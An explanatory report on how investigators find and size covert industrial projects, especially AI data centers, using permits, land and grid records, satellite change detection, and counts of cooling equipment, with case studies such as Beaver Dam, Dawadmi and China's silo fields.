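# Detecting covert industrial buildouts through satellites, trade records and permits

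## What a large industrial project leaves behind

A covert buildout is the construction of a factory, power plant, data center, stockpile or other physical capacity whose existence, size, owner or purpose someone hides from the public or a state. Investigators outside government look for such projects through open-source intelligence, which draws on information that anyone may lawfully obtain or buy, such as satellite images, permit files, customs data, company registers and job ads. Many recent examples are data centers, which companies are building in large numbers, often under confidentiality agreements with local officials. Researchers who study possible treaties on AI want to know whether anyone could hide a data center.

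The builder of a large plant needs land from a seller, power from a utility, permission from several public offices, machines from manufacturers and the labor of many hundreds of people. Each of these parties has some evidence of the project, usually well before the plant starts running.

### From land purchase to opening day

A hypothetical data center in an American county draws 100 megawatts at full load, enough for roughly 100,000 H100-equivalents (one H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip). *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research group that tracks such sites, gives a typical cost near $30 billion per gigawatt, so this data center would cost about $3 billion. The schedule below is a composite. Real projects differ from it, and the paperwork is different outside the United States.

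| Stage | Trace | Who holds it | Time before opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land purchase | Offers to landowners, deeds, confidentiality agreements | Sellers, county land office, development officials | 2 to 4 years |
| Grid request | Application for a large connection | Utility, grid operator | 2 to 4 years, more where queues are long |
| Equipment orders | Contracts for transformers, switchgear, chillers | Manufacturers, lenders | 2 to 3 years |
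| Zoning and permits | Council agendas, air permit application, stormwater notice | Local, state and federal offices | 1.5 to 3 years |
| Site clearing | Bare earth, fences, access roads | Anyone with an image or a view | 1 to 2 years |
| Building shell | Foundations, steel, roof, a large workforce | The same, plus contractors and crews | 5 to 18 months |
| Equipment delivery | Chillers, generators and transformers on the ground | Haulers, customs offices, image buyers | Last 6 months or so |
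| Power connection | Finished substation, live lines | Utility, image buyers | Last few months |
| Hiring | Ads for a few dozen permanent posts | Job boards, recruits | Last few months |
| Operation | Heat, noise, electricity use | Neighbors, utility, owners of thermal sensors | From opening day |

The early years of a project produce documents and conversations but almost nothing that a satellite could photograph. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis write in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that the path from land purchase to delivery can take more than four years. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* gives a shorter range of 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. The first trace may be only a conversation. Kainz (2025), in *How NDAs keep AI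 data center details hidden from Americans*, describes a farmer named Grosser who received a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) that promised limited information about a project's purpose, timeline and size, but not the buyer's name. Grosser refused to sign and so remained free to talk.

If the sale goes through, the deed will probably carry an unfamiliar name. Most independent developers buy land through a company they set up for that one deal, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *Data Center Development Series*, so a shell company (one with little business of its own) on a deed is weak evidence of secrecy.

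The request for electricity is harder to keep small. Federal officials treat any demand above 20 megawatts as a "large load", and the imagined plant needs 100. Majkut, Garcia and Gilchrist report in *Large Load Reform* that developers in some regions wait as long as seven years for a grid connection. The builder must also order equipment early. The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines* puts the average American lead time at about 128 weeks (two and a half years) for large power transformers and three to five years for the biggest units. Manufacturers may therefore know about a plant before construction starts. A builder who generates power on site can avoid part of the grid queue, but must find turbines, which are scarcer than transformers, and obtain an air permit to run them.

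Large projects also leave permit records, and several filings are due before construction begins. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires stormwater permit coverage for construction that disturbs an acre or more. Under the 2017 version of its permit, the operator of a new site had to file notice at least 14 days before work began. A power plant with a tall stack also requires an aviation notice. According to the State of Oregon, the federal height threshold is 200 feet and the notice is due at least 45 days before construction. Developers have traditionally needed an air permit before laying foundations for polluting equipment, but in May 2026 the EPA proposed loosening that rule. Sidley Austin's *EPA Proposal Could Reduce New Source Review-Related Delays for Major Construction Projects* (2026) explains that the change would let developers start some site work before receiving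 the permit. Satellite images might then show cleared ground before the approved permit appears in the records.

The Ajman data center in the United Arab Emirates, also a 100-megawatt project, shows how much warning clearing can give. The Federation of American Scientists found two fenced construction yards at the site in an image from May 3, 2024, more than five months before Khazna, the builder, announced the project on October 15. But the Federation was looking back at a site that Khazna had already named. An analyst in May 2024 would have seen two yards near a housing development and nothing to identify them as the start of a data center.

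Many more people know something about a project once its walls go up. JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by the state legislature's audit commission, puts construction of a single building at 12 to 18 months, with about 1,500 workers on site at the peak. A typical finished building of 250,000 square feet employs about 50 people, half of them contractors, so construction hiring leaves a far stronger trace than the hiring of permanent staff. Photographs of the foundations taken before the roof goes on can also hint at how many rows of computer racks the building will hold. Epoch AI assumes that a building first operates 150 days after the roof is closed, unless cooling or power equipment is late.

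Some builders move much faster. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) dates land clearing at one Meta site, where the company housed chips in industrial tents, to April 27, 2025, and the first structures to June 22, eight weeks later. SynMax, which sells satellite monitoring, treats such projects as outliers, but they mean an investigator can't count on clearing alone to give more than eight weeks' warning before structures appear.

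### Existence, size, owner and purpose

A builder can hide a plant's existence, size, ownership or purpose. Hiding one does not require hiding the others, and they tend to become known at different times.

A project's existence is easiest to hide before construction begins. Wisconsin Watch (2026) found that the city development corporation in Beaver Dam, Wisconsin, had signed an NDA covering even "the existence of the project". Once 520 acres had been cleared, the project could no longer be hidden. A project's size can remain unclear even when the site is visible, because a view of the roof does not establish how much power the equipment beneath it draws, and builders may overstate or conceal it. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe a promised 5-gigawatt "Data City" where satellite images showed no physical progress. At xAI's Memphis site, by contrast, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines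 where only 15 were permitted.

Public records may not identify a project's real owner or user. In Piqua, Ohio, the city commission fast-tracked a data center and granted it a tax abatement while residents knew only the name J5 LLC. Hunterbrook Media's *Meta Secretly Behind $1B Ohio Data Center Facing Community Pushback* identified Meta as the company behind it. Even a known owner may rent the machines to someone else under a private contract, and the tenant of an AI data center can matter more than its owner.

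Rosemount, Minnesota, is a clear case of a visible site with a secret purpose. For more than a year, according to GovTech's *Minnesota Data Center Approvals Happening With Secrecy*, officials used the name "Project Bigfoot" in public meetings and city documents. The council approved a development plan and rezoned the land without publicly saying that the building would be a data center, and Meta worked through a front company called Jimnist LLC. Residents could find the land on a map and follow the votes, but neither revealed what the building would do. Better satellite images would not have helped them at that stage, because the purpose was recorded in an agreement and known to a few officials.

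### Who is watching

Neighbors have an advantage over satellites because they are there every day. They see trucks, hear of offers for nearby farms and, once a site opens, may live with the constant low-frequency hum that JLARC describes at some sites. But they usually lack an explanation for what they notice. Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) reported that near Boyce, Louisiana, where work was starting on a 300-acre data center site, a beekeeper named Hensel was still asking why there was so little information.

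Local regulators know at least part of what is being built, because they read the applications and can demand more information before they approve anything. But many agree to keep what they know confidential. An NBC News review of more than 30 data center proposals in 14 states found that in a majority, local officials had signed NDAs and worked with apparent shell companies (Quartz, 2026). Other regulators know less than their position suggests. Hood County rejected a developer's concept plan because it lacked information about the water supply, and the developer then sued the county (Texas Tribune).

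Journalists can get such files released and compare towns. The Minnesota Star Tribune asked 12 cities with known proposals whether they had signed nondisclosure agreements and found only four that never had. It also used public records to show that "Project Loon" in Hermantown was a data center, after the city had turned away residents who asked whether it was one.

Research groups and investors look for projects across whole countries. Researchers tend to publish their methods, while investors can pay for more frequent images and often keep the results to themselves or sell them. SemiAnalysis says it reviews every site in its model dozens of times a year. Hunterbrook combines a newsroom with an investment affiliate, which *What Lies Beneath* (Daldrup and Ahn, 2026) discloses alongside its reporting on a Georgia data center. A trader has a reason to find a delayed plant early and perhaps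 to stay quiet about it for a while. Neither researchers nor investors have a right to enter a building or read a private contract.

Intelligence services can use more than satellite images, trade records and permits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists spies and other human sources, intercepted communications and analysis of power grids among the means of finding a secret data center. These methods matter most in countries that publish few permits. Governments can also limit what everyone else sees. The Federation of American Scientists' *Now You Don't* (2026) criticizes Google for obscuring images on Google Earth at governments' request.

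### Noticing, understanding and acting

Noticing a site means learning that someone is building there. Understanding it means knowing what the plant is, how big it is and whose it is. Acting means that someone with the power to change the outcome uses that power. Months can pass between these steps, and the dates are known for Beaver Dam.

The development corporation signed its NDA with a shell company, Balloonist LLC, on December 1, 2023. In July 2024 the city council voted 12 to 0 for an agreement with a second shell company, Degas LLC, and neither the agenda nor the minutes mentioned a data center. In November the council created a special tax district to help fund the project. The agenda and minutes again did not mention a data center, but the November agreement did. A careful reader of that agreement could have understood the project's purpose about three months before officials announced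 a "potential data center project" in February 2025. A news report named Meta as the likely company that April, and Meta confirmed it in December. Construction was under way by January 2026, when the whole story was public.

Menomonie, across the state, had signed with the same Balloonist LLC in February 2024. Two months later its council amended a land-use ordinance so that "warehousing" included data centers. The public learned of the $1.6 billion proposal in July 2025, about 17 months after the signing, and by September the mayor had put it on hold. Public knowledge had more effect in Menomonie, most likely because the town still had a decision to make. An investigator who wants to affect a project, not just describe it, has to understand it while some permit, vote or delivery is still pending.

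### Signature, base rate, recall and precision

A signature is one or more observable features that set one kind of facility apart from others. A big flat roof is a poor signature of a data center, since warehouses have them too. The Federation of American Scientists suggests looking around the edges of the building. If there are only trucks and loading areas, it is probably a warehouse, while fans, rows of generators and a substation point to a data center. These are only guidelines, since builders in hot countries, for example, may put a substation indoors.

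The base rate is how common the target is among all the places examined. Large data centers are rare. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites an estimate, with 70 percent confidence, of 335 to 1,325 worldwide above 10 megawatts, and covert ones must be rarer still. Base rates also apply to documents, such as requests for grid power. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator was assessing more than 410 gigawatts of requests from large users, nearly five times the state's record demand. Knuhtsen and colleagues dismiss 311 gigawatts of that as phantom data center demand, so a single grid request in Texas is a weak sign that anyone will build.

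Recall is the share of real targets that a search finds. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the group's database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. Epoch AI can estimate this because chip sales provide an independent total for comparison. No such total exists for most covert projects, so an investigator who has found five hidden plants cannot estimate the search's recall.

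Precision is the share of a search's alarms that are real targets, and it depends heavily on the base rate. Write r for recall, b for the base rate and f for the share of innocent places that set off a false alarm. Then:

precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

Suppose a region has 10,000 large new buildings, of which 20 are data centers. A program that catches 90 percent of the data centers and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other buildings will flag 18 data centers and about 100 other buildings, for a precision of roughly 15 percent. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1 percent raises precision to 64 percent, with no change in recall. If only one of the 20 data centers is covert, even a perfect list of data centers will include 19 that are not, and images alone will not show which one is covert.

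Smaller sites are harder to detect because they have weaker signatures and more lookalikes. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents (about 10 megawatts, a tenth the size of the imagined plant) are still mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite, but that finding hidden capacity becomes intractable as the size threshold falls.

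## Searching wide areas for new construction

An investigator who has a company name or a county can go straight to images of the likely site, but finding a site that nobody has mentioned requires searching a wide area. Epoch AI finds many of the data centers it tracks through news, rumors and existing databases. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch's warning that some sites will be too obscure to turn up in those sources. Many data centers smaller than 100 megawatts could escape notice.

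Broad-area search means looking through images of a large region for sites whose locations are not known beforehand. It usually relies on change detection, which compares images of the same ground from different dates to find where someone has built or cleared something. This is hard because ordinary construction is common and the sharpest images cover the least ground.

### Choosing a sensor

Satellite images differ mainly in resolution (the width of ground that one pixel covers) and revisit time (the interval between chances to image the same place). Most of the figures below come from *Automated Global-Scale Detection and Characterization of Anthropogenic Activity* (Goldberg, Ratto and colleagues, 2023), which describes a US intelligence research program on detecting construction.

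| Source | Resolution | Time between images | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat 8 | 30 m | About 15 days | Free | A small factory fills only a few pixels |
| Sentinel-2 | 10 m | 5 to 10 days | Free | Cloud, and too coarse to identify equipment |
| Planet daily images | 3 to 5 m | 1 day | Commercial license | Cloud, and little detail on small equipment |
| WorldView | 0.3 to 0.5 m | 1 to 6 months | Commercial license | Narrow view, irregular coverage |
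| Sentinel-1 radar | About 20 m | 12 days per satellite | Free | Hard to interpret |

Landsat (American) and Sentinel-2 (European) photograph nearly all land on a fixed schedule, so an investigator can also look back over several years. Using these images no longer takes a large budget, and the Center for Progressive Reform (2026) demonstrated free, open-source tools for this work in a webinar for people tracking data centers. WorldView and Planet images generally require separate commercial licenses (Ramirez, Overman and colleagues, 2026, *Geospatial-Temporal Sensemaking of Remote Sensing Activity Detections with Multimodal Large Language Model*). A customer can order a new WorldView image, but has to know where to point the satellite. The same is true of BlackSky. Its satellites can image a place up to 15 times a day between dawn and dusk, according to the company's own researchers (McVicar,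 Avant and colleagues, 2025, *Smartflow*), but this helps more with watching a site than with finding one.

Radar works at night and through cloud, but its images are much harder to read than photographs. *SpaceNet 6* (2020) tested a baseline program that outlined buildings in radar images, and it achieved an F1 score of 0.21. F1 combines precision p and recall r as 2pr/(p + r), so a perfect program scores 1 and a program that is weak on either measure scores low. Without earlier training on ordinary photographs, the program scored only 0.135. *Detecting the Presence of Vehicles and Equipment in SAR Imagery* (Harner, Groener and Pritt, 2020) took on an easier task, using the texture of free Sentinel-1 radar images to judge how much construction-like activity there was at a location chosen in advance.

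### Starting coarse and ending fine

One square kilometer takes 10,000 pixels at 10-meter resolution and 4 million at half a meter. Searching a whole country with the sharper images would mean buying and processing 400 times as many pixels, and most places have no recent sharp image to buy. Analysts therefore normally start with coarse images, which are good enough to show that something has changed, and save the sharp ones for places that look promising.

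*Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (2020) reports that its program searched all 119,000 square kilometers of Pennsylvania for fracking wells in two hours on a single graphics processor, and marked about 3,200. A search for aircraft over the Crimean Peninsula, a much smaller area, took 12 hours because aircraft require sharper images. In a blind test in North Dakota, the program found 90% of the wells, and 85% of the sites it marked were wells.

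Wells are easy to search for because they look much alike. Solar panels and wind turbines do too, and *Global Renewables Watch* (2025) mapped them worldwide, with construction dates going back to October 2017. Even with such similar objects, it needed a second model to filter out false positives. Factories vary much more in shape, and the first sign of one is usually bare earth.

Analysts who wait for sharp images can miss construction for years, as happened at a missile plant near Dawadmi, Saudi Arabia. An analyst writing for Jane's identified the site as a missile base in 2013. Researchers at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California knew this but gave the site low priority, checking it every few years when a new high-resolution image appeared free on Google Earth. They noticed major construction in 2018, worked with Planet to get a sharper image, and concluded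 the site was a Chinese-supplied factory for ballistic missiles. In late 2019 US officials confirmed that the intelligence agencies had reached the same conclusion. Yet the construction had been detectable in free 30-meter Landsat images since late 2014, as the center's researchers admit in Trajectory Magazine's *Land Use for Nonproliferation Applications*.

The researchers first ran a commercial change-detection program on Landsat images from April 2013 and November 2014, but it detected only changes in shadows. They then used software to sort the pixels of the 2013 image into 30 classes by the light they reflected. One class captured most of the buildings and some of the disturbed earth, and it covered far more ground in the 2014 image. The match was imperfect, but at this stage a search only has to identify places for an analyst to examine more closely.

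The researchers already knew about the site when they ran this comparison. The result is good evidence that coarse images contained the clue four years early, but it does not show how many false alarms the same method would raise across all of Saudi Arabia.

Like shadows, seasonal changes in crops and leaves can be mistaken for clearing or construction. A field that is green in June and brown in November can look newly cleared. Comparing images from the same season helps. Janosov's *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers* controlled for season when measuring how much vegetation builders had removed.

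### The SMART program's test

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, set out to automate this kind of search with a program called SMART. Kitware's *GeoWATCH Overview* reports that five teams took part, and *Tracking Changes on Earth's Surface* dates the first phase from January 2021 to April 2022. The teams' systems received only a region and a range of dates. They had to find their own images, handle cloud and sensor faults, and return an outline of each construction site with start and end dates.

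The target was "heavy construction" on sites larger than 8,000 square meters, a little more than a soccer field. This included the whole disturbed area, such as access roads and storage yards. Heavy construction covered factories, power plants, warehouses, shopping malls and apartment buildings, but not detached houses, golf courses, roads, solar fields or parking lots. A system that flagged every patch of bare earth would therefore score badly.

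To score the systems, the organizers needed a list of the true sites. Goldberg and colleagues describe making one covering 25 regions, more than 4,600 square kilometers in total, over more than seven and a half years from January 2014. When they wrote, it had 1,174 real construction sites and 516 misleading ones. The organizers gave the teams 17 regions for training and kept 8 for the test.

Government construction databases were incomplete, unreliable or inaccessible in many countries, so the labelers searched old Google Earth images by eye. This was slow and may have missed some sites. If a program found a site that every labeler had missed, it would count as a false alarm. The organizers had two independent groups label the same 50 sites, and the groups agreed substantially on boundaries and phases. But those sites had already been found, so the check could not show how many others were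 missed.

### How GeoWATCH searches

Kitware, an American software company, led one of the five teams and published its system, GeoWATCH, as open-source code. *GeoWATCH for Detecting Heavy Construction in Heterogeneous Time Series of Satellite Images* (Crall, Greenwell and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure, which is roughly as follows.

1. **Average each year.** For each satellite source, the program takes the median of every pixel over a year and so turns dozens of images into one. A cloud or a parked truck that appears in only a few of the images drops out.
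2. **Score every pixel.** A neural network compares the yearly images, along with a set of measurements of how the land has changed over time, and gives each 10-meter pixel a score for how likely construction is there.
3. **Propose sites.** The program keeps each pixel's highest score from any year and draws outlines around groups of pixels above 0.375. It throws away outlines smaller than 7,200 square meters or larger than 8 square kilometers.
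4. **Estimate the dates.** It averages the scores inside each outline year by year and drops any year below 0.3. The years that remain give a first estimate of when construction began and ended.
5. **Look closer.** For the surviving outlines only, it fetches all available WorldView images and the least cloudy Sentinel-2 image of each month, at resolutions down to 2 meters. A second pass labels each observation as site preparation, active construction or neither, corrects the outline and the dates, and rejects sites that show no construction.

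Suppose, with invented numbers, that the average scores inside one outline are 0.08 in 2016, 0.12 in 2017, 0.41 in 2018, 0.63 in 2019, 0.34 in 2020 and 0.10 in 2021. Step 4 would date the project to 2018 through 2020. Step 5 might then find bare earth in an image from May 2018 and the last active construction in September 2020, and the program would report those dates instead.

Averaging images over a year makes the search more reliable but slower. It works well for reconstructing what happened between 2014 and 2021. An investigator who wants to find a site while a permit is still pending can't wait for a year of images, and would have to accept shorter averages with more cloud and more false alarms. A yearly image is almost useless as a warning when a company builds as fast as Meta does with its industrial tents.

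GeoWATCH's size limit could also exclude some data centers. *How to Catch a GPU*, discussed in the previous section, puts the floor area of a 10-megawatt data center at roughly 2,000 square meters. Such a building would pass the filter only if the cleared land around it brought the total to 7,200 square meters.

### How well the search worked

*WATCH*, the Kitware team's paper (Greenwell, Crall and colleagues, 2024), gives detailed results for an earlier version of the system that used only free Landsat and Sentinel-2 images. Its average F1 score over 17 regions was 43.1 percent. If precision and recall were equal, the system would have found about 43 percent of the real sites, and about 57 percent of its alarms would have been false.

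The program's score ranged from zero in the worst region to 71 percent in the best, so a user who moved it to a new country could not have known in advance how well it would work there. It also wrongly marked an average of 2.5 percent of the ground without construction. At that rate, it would wrongly mark about 3,000 square kilometers in an area the size of Pennsylvania. A mostly rural state might produce fewer false alarms, because the test regions included fast-growing cities.

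The result depended a good deal on training. A version trained from scratch on the raw satellite images alone scored 30.5 percent, and adding land-cover maps and other processed features raised the score to 36 percent. The team reached 43.1 percent by repeatedly retraining its best earlier model.

Crall and colleagues show that later versions did better, with F1 scores rising over 18 months in both the training regions and the regions the organizers had withheld. Kitware's *IARPA SMART Project Builds on Construction Detection Mission* (2024) reports that the team had exceeded its targets for detecting construction by the end of the program's second phase, but this is the company's own account and does not state the targets.

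The published system was also tiny by current standards. It had 2 million parameters and was trained on a single graphics card, so I would not treat its score as the limit of what a search can do now.

Identifying the phase of construction was harder than finding the site. Goldberg and colleagues shortened their list of phases because labelers could not reliably tell the phases apart in the available images. Early results suggested that classifying the phase and predicting the end date were still difficult with the shorter list. Ramirez and colleagues have since turned the SMART labels into tens of thousands of questions and answers about Sentinel-2 images, to train language models that could describe a site as, say, a likely data center. They have built the training system but have not reported its accuracy.

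### A data center classifier and its false alarms

Joshua Clymer's Data Center Classifier (2025) searches satellite images only for data centers, whereas SMART looked for almost any kind of construction. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that the classifier found every data center above 10 megawatts in the available sample and missed all four smaller ones, which drew 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

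Four misses are too few to establish a boundary at 10 megawatts, and *How to Catch a GPU* cautions that its figure rests on this single analysis. The paper also gives no false-alarm rate for the classifier, and the precision of a search can't be calculated without one.

Take a region with 1,000,000 buildings, of which 100 are targets. A classifier with 95 percent recall finds 95 of them. If it wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of the other 999,900 buildings, it produces about 1,000 false alarms as well:

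- real targets found: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- false alarms: 0.001 × 999,900 ≈ 1,000
- precision: 95 / 1,095 ≈ 8.7 percent

So more than 10 of every 11 alarms are false, even though the classifier correctly clears 99.9 percent of innocent buildings. For half the alarms to be real, it could flag no more than about one innocent building in 10,500.

This may still be a useful search. If an analyst needs ten minutes to check each alarm against a sharper image, the whole list takes about 180 hours, or a month of work for one person. If that check keeps 95 percent of the real targets and removes 95 percent of the false alarms, about 90 targets and 50 false alarms remain, and precision rises to 64 percent. This assumes that the second check makes different mistakes from the first. A cold-storage warehouse with rows of cooling units on its roof might cause a false alarm in both.

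If the million buildings included only one target instead of 100, the same classifier would still raise about 1,000 false alarms, and the analyst would do a month's work on a list with a 95 percent chance of including the one real site. Investigators therefore narrow the region before they run the classifier, for example to land near large power lines. They may then miss a site if the builder chose an unusual place.

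### China's missile silo fields

People made some of the best-known discoveries by examining images themselves, helped by the sites' distinctive features. On June 30, 2021, The Washington Post reported that Decker Eveleth and Jeffrey Lewis had used commercial satellite images from Planet to identify 119 nearly identical construction sites in the desert near Yumen, in China's Gansu province. Both worked at the James Martin Center, which had been late to find the Dawadmi site. The Yumen sites stood about three kilometers apart in a grid. Dome-shaped shelters covered many of them, and crews were digging round pits at the others. The shelters and pits matched those at missile silos that researchers had already studied elsewhere in China.

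Less than four weeks later, Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists announced a second field, at a much earlier stage of construction, near Hami in Xinjiang. They counted at least 14 silos covered by shelters and another 19 sites where soil had been cleared for silos, and estimated from the grid's layout that the finished field would hold about 110. In August a researcher at the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute identified a third field, near Ordos in Inner Mongolia.

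The Federation dates the start of construction to March 2020 at Yumen and March 2021 at Hami. Yumen therefore went about 15 months without public notice, and Hami less than five. Hami was most likely noticed sooner because by July 2021 people knew what a silo field looked like and were searching for another.

These discoveries are weaker evidence about states. After the second one, US Strategic Command said the public had discovered what the command had been saying all along, which suggests that the American government already knew.

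The silos were also unusually well suited to this kind of search because they stood in open desert with few similar objects nearby, and their regular spacing made the whole field far easier to recognize than any one silo. A single new factory in an industrial suburb would be harder to find because it lacks both advantages.

### Europe's arms factories

In August 2025, the Financial Times started with a list of 150 sites where 37 companies make ammunition and missiles in Europe, and used data from more than 1,000 radar satellite passes to measure where the ground or buildings had changed. Radar suited the job because it works through cloud, which covers much of Europe for long stretches of the year, and because averaging many passes over the same place makes lasting changes, such as a new hall, stand out from the random speckle in each image.

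About a third of the sites showed signs of expansion or construction. The area of change grew from 790,000 square meters in 2020 and 2021 to 2.8 million in 2024 and 2025. These measurements let the newspaper compare governments' promises to rearm with what companies were building, without relying on the companies' statements.

Because the journalists knew where to look, they avoided most of the base-rate problem. A change inside the fence of an ammunition plant is probably related to ammunition, while a similar change at a random place in Europe would probably be a warehouse or a supermarket. But such a study can't find a factory that is missing from its list. It also measures area rather than output, so the total includes a new parking lot but not a new production line inside an old hall.

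### What a search of images will miss

Cloud is the most common obstacle. It leaves fewer usable images in some of the places where investigators most need them. Goldberg and colleagues found that sharp images, already infrequent, were even rarer in cloudy regions. Free radar imagery can fill part of the gap by showing that something has changed, but identifying the change usually takes a clear photograph.

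Building a plant underground hides it, but some of the construction work is still visible from above. Crews have to remove rock and dump it somewhere, and they need an entrance, a road and often a power line. A search can detect these signs if they are large enough, though an existing mine or quarry nearby would also explain most of them. Surface images allow only a rough estimate of the plant's size, based on the volume of excavated rock.

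Change detection has more trouble with existing buildings, because a company that moves into one may never clear any land. xAI put its first Memphis data center in a former appliance factory. The SMART organizers set their systems to ignore work on existing roofs, which may be almost the only visible change when a factory conversion begins. New cooling units, generators or a substation may still appear outside, but they are much smaller than a construction site, so detecting them requires sharper images. Thermal imagery, which records emitted heat, can help once the equipment is running.

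Investigators also depend on the companies and governments that control the images. In March 2025 the United States suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images supplied through an American government program, and restored it within days. A year later, during the war with Iran, Planet delayed images of the region by 14 days. Reuters reported that in April 2026 the company told customers it would withhold the images indefinitely at the US government's request.

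A two-week delay in releasing images hardly matters when a factory takes two years to build, but an indefinite delay removes the daily record and some of the sharp images that an analyst needs to check an alarm. The coarse images remain available because European public bodies run the Sentinel satellites, and an American request to American companies does not affect them. An investigator could still notice that someone had cleared 20 hectares of desert, but might have to wait months to learn whether the new building was a warehouse or a missile plant.

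## Working out what a site is and how big it is

A wide search produces a list of places where someone seems to be building. Identifying each site takes a sharper image and some knowledge of what different plants need to run. The equipment outside a building is more informative than the walls and roof, which look much the same everywhere. The equipment also gives a rough idea of the plant's size, because a cooling unit or transformer of a given size can handle only so much heat or power.

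### Telling a data center from other buildings

To identify a data center, Epoch AI looks for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation together. Computers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which the cooling equipment moves outdoors. The generators keep the machines running through a power cut. A building that draws tens of megawatts takes its power from high-voltage lines, so it needs a substation nearby, with transformers to lower the voltage. A warehouse needs very little of this equipment. A factory may need all three, but usually not in such quantity around a single building.

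The table combines guidance from Epoch AI and the Federation of American Scientists. The Federation's analyst could identify most of these features in images with 50-centimeter pixels. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer.

| Feature | Appearance from above | Resolution needed | Possible confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared land, large roof | Bare earth, then a pale flat rectangle | 10 m | Almost any large building |
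| Substation | Gray lot with steel frames, transformers and cables | 50 cm | A substation that serves the neighbors |
| Backup generators | Rows of long, thin boxes without fans | 50 cm | Storage containers |
| Gas turbines | Larger units with round exhaust stacks | 50 cm | Backup generators |
| Cooling towers | Blocks with a few large round fans | 50 cm | Air-cooled condensers |
| Air-cooled chillers | Boxes with many small fans | 30 cm or finer | Cooling for a hospital or hotel |

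Cooling towers shed heat by evaporating water, while air-cooled chillers blow air over coils of refrigerant. An analyst estimating a site's power has to tell them apart, because a tower fan removes much more heat than a chiller fan.

Some data centers have no visible substation or no visible fans. In China, the substation is often inside a plain rectangular building, with only the cables showing. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, even though a data center built this way can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as companies pack more power into each building.

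Heavy power lines are a useful clue that a site may be a large data center, but they aren't enough to identify one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, notes that even public satellite images show the lines that feed aluminum smelters and desalination plants, which need about as much power as a large data center. Other features usually tell these sites apart. A smelter has halls hundreds of meters long, and most big desalination plants are by the sea.

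It is harder to tell an AI data center from an ordinary one. Some of the newest AI chips need liquid cooling, which might look different from outside, but according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a government could probably hide the difference fairly easily.

A company that reuses its normal building design may be recognizable from the air even if it bought the land through a shell company. When Epoch AI read that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, its analysts searched images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana.

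An explosives works is recognizable more by its layout than by its equipment. The buildings are small and far apart, often with earth banks around them, so that an explosion in one does not set off the next. An ammunition depot has similar banks, but its storehouses are usually identical and stand in regular rows, whereas a works has buildings of many shapes with pipes or covered walkways between them.

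The spacing also gives a hint about the quantity of explosive. Safety rules commonly set the required distance in proportion to the cube root of the explosive's weight, so doubling the gap allows eight times as much. The weight calculated from the gap is only an upper limit, since the builder may have left more room than the rules require.

### Why small sites look ordinary

The data center classifier described in the previous section found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and none below that size. *How to Catch a GPU* suggests that it missed the smaller sites because smaller data centers have more ordinary cooling equipment.

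A 10-megawatt data center has tall arrays of cooling towers or a large chiller plant beside a building of only about 2,000 square meters. That is an odd combination. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of the others do. (The country has several million commercial buildings, so 3 percent is still a large number, though few of those would have enough towers to remove 10 megawatts of heat.)

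These towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts. At 1 megawatt, suppliers' standard designs use air-cooled chillers, the long boxes also found on the roofs of hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 0.1 megawatts, the whole data center fits in a 12-meter container, and its cooling looks like the packaged air-conditioning units on 43 percent of American commercial buildings. A sharper image would not help much with a site this small, because nothing outside looks unusual.

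### From fans to megawatts

For larger sites, Epoch AI uses the cooling equipment to estimate electrical capacity. An analyst identifies the type of cooling unit, counts the units and their fans, and measures the fans or the floor space that each unit takes up. A statistical model, which Epoch AI fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, then predicts how much heat one unit can remove. Two formulas convert the result into power:

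- IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead
- total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the power that the computers and their network equipment draw at full load. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the capacity of the whole facility divided by the IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has evidence of a different value. The cooling overhead is a number between 1 and the peak PUE that accounts for heat from lights and power supplies, which the cooling system also has to remove.

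Suppose a site has 60 chillers that can each remove 2 megawatts of heat, for a total of 120 megawatts (these numbers are invented). Dividing by a cooling overhead of 1.2 gives an IT power of 100 megawatts. Multiplying that by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives 140 megawatts for the whole facility.

Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, provided a good test of the first step. An image of one building shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. From this, the model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, or about 15 megawatts per fan. A permit document gives the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By the industry's usual conversion, 3 gallons a minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", which is 4,396 watts:

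144,480 / 3 × 4,396 watts ≈ 211.7 megawatts

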